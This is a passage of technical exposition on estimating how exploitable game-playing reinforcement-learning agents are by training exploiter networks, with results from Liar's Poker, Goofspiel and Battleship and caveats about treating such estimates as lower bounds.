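*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) applied this approach to Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker. Each player holds a private set of digits, and players take turns making higher bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. Each exploiter used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q values defined earlier, with three hidden layers of only 64 units. Each trained for 1 million steps in one seat.

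In the two-player version, with three digits per hand, Solly won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players. Against the exploiter it won 44% of 1,000 hands and lost 0.12 units a hand, with a standard error of 0.03. The standard error in the human match was 0.10, so a weakness of this size could easily have gone unnoticed there.

In the three-player version, an exploiter played against two copies of Solly. It earned about 1 unit a round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against much later versions. An exploiter that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Three-player games lack the guarantees that make exploitability useful with two players, but the test still shows how much one player could gain while the other two keep their strategies.

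Dewey and colleagues also tried a DQN with hidden layers four times as large, and it won no more than the smaller one. They take this as confirmation that network size was not limiting the exploiter. This test doesn't rule out other limits, such as too little exploration or a learning method poorly suited to the game, and they describe their result as a lower bound.

An exploiter can also be part of the main agent's training. *Nash-DQN-Exploiter*, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains two networks together, and the second estimates how the main agent's current strategy would do against a best response. CFR-BR used a similar idea in limit hold'em, but it calculated best responses instead of learning estimates. Because the main agent keeps changing during training, a tester still needs a separate exploiter to measure the final version.

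*NashDreamer* uses a more careful procedure to measure finished agents. The researchers froze each agent and trained ten exploiters with PPO against each seat, using the same settings but different random starting points. Each exploiter trained for 3,000 steps, a tenth of the longest agent training run, and then played 100,000 games. They took the best result for each of the two seats and added them to get approximate NashConv.

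Taking the best of ten exploiters, rather than the average of all ten, raised approximate NashConv from 0.093 to 0.168 for the least exploitable agent in 13-card Goofspiel, and from 0.612 to 0.817 for the least exploitable agent in Battleship. A tester who trained only one exploiter could therefore have reported a much lower figure by chance.

The researchers also checked whether the exploiters had trained for long enough. An exploiter that earns less than the victim would earn against itself is clearly not a best response. None of the figures based on the best exploiters failed this test. The only average that failed was the one for the least exploitable Goofspiel agent, in two of its ten training runs.

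An exploiter that passes the check did at least as well as a copy of the victim, but it may still be far from a best response. The paper therefore warns against comparing its figures with exact NashConv or with results from a different amount of exploiter training. Even with equal training, an exploiter may find a smaller share of the remaining weaknesses as the victim improves, so a falling score like Solly's can mean that the victim has become less exploitable, that its weaknesses have become harder to find, or both.
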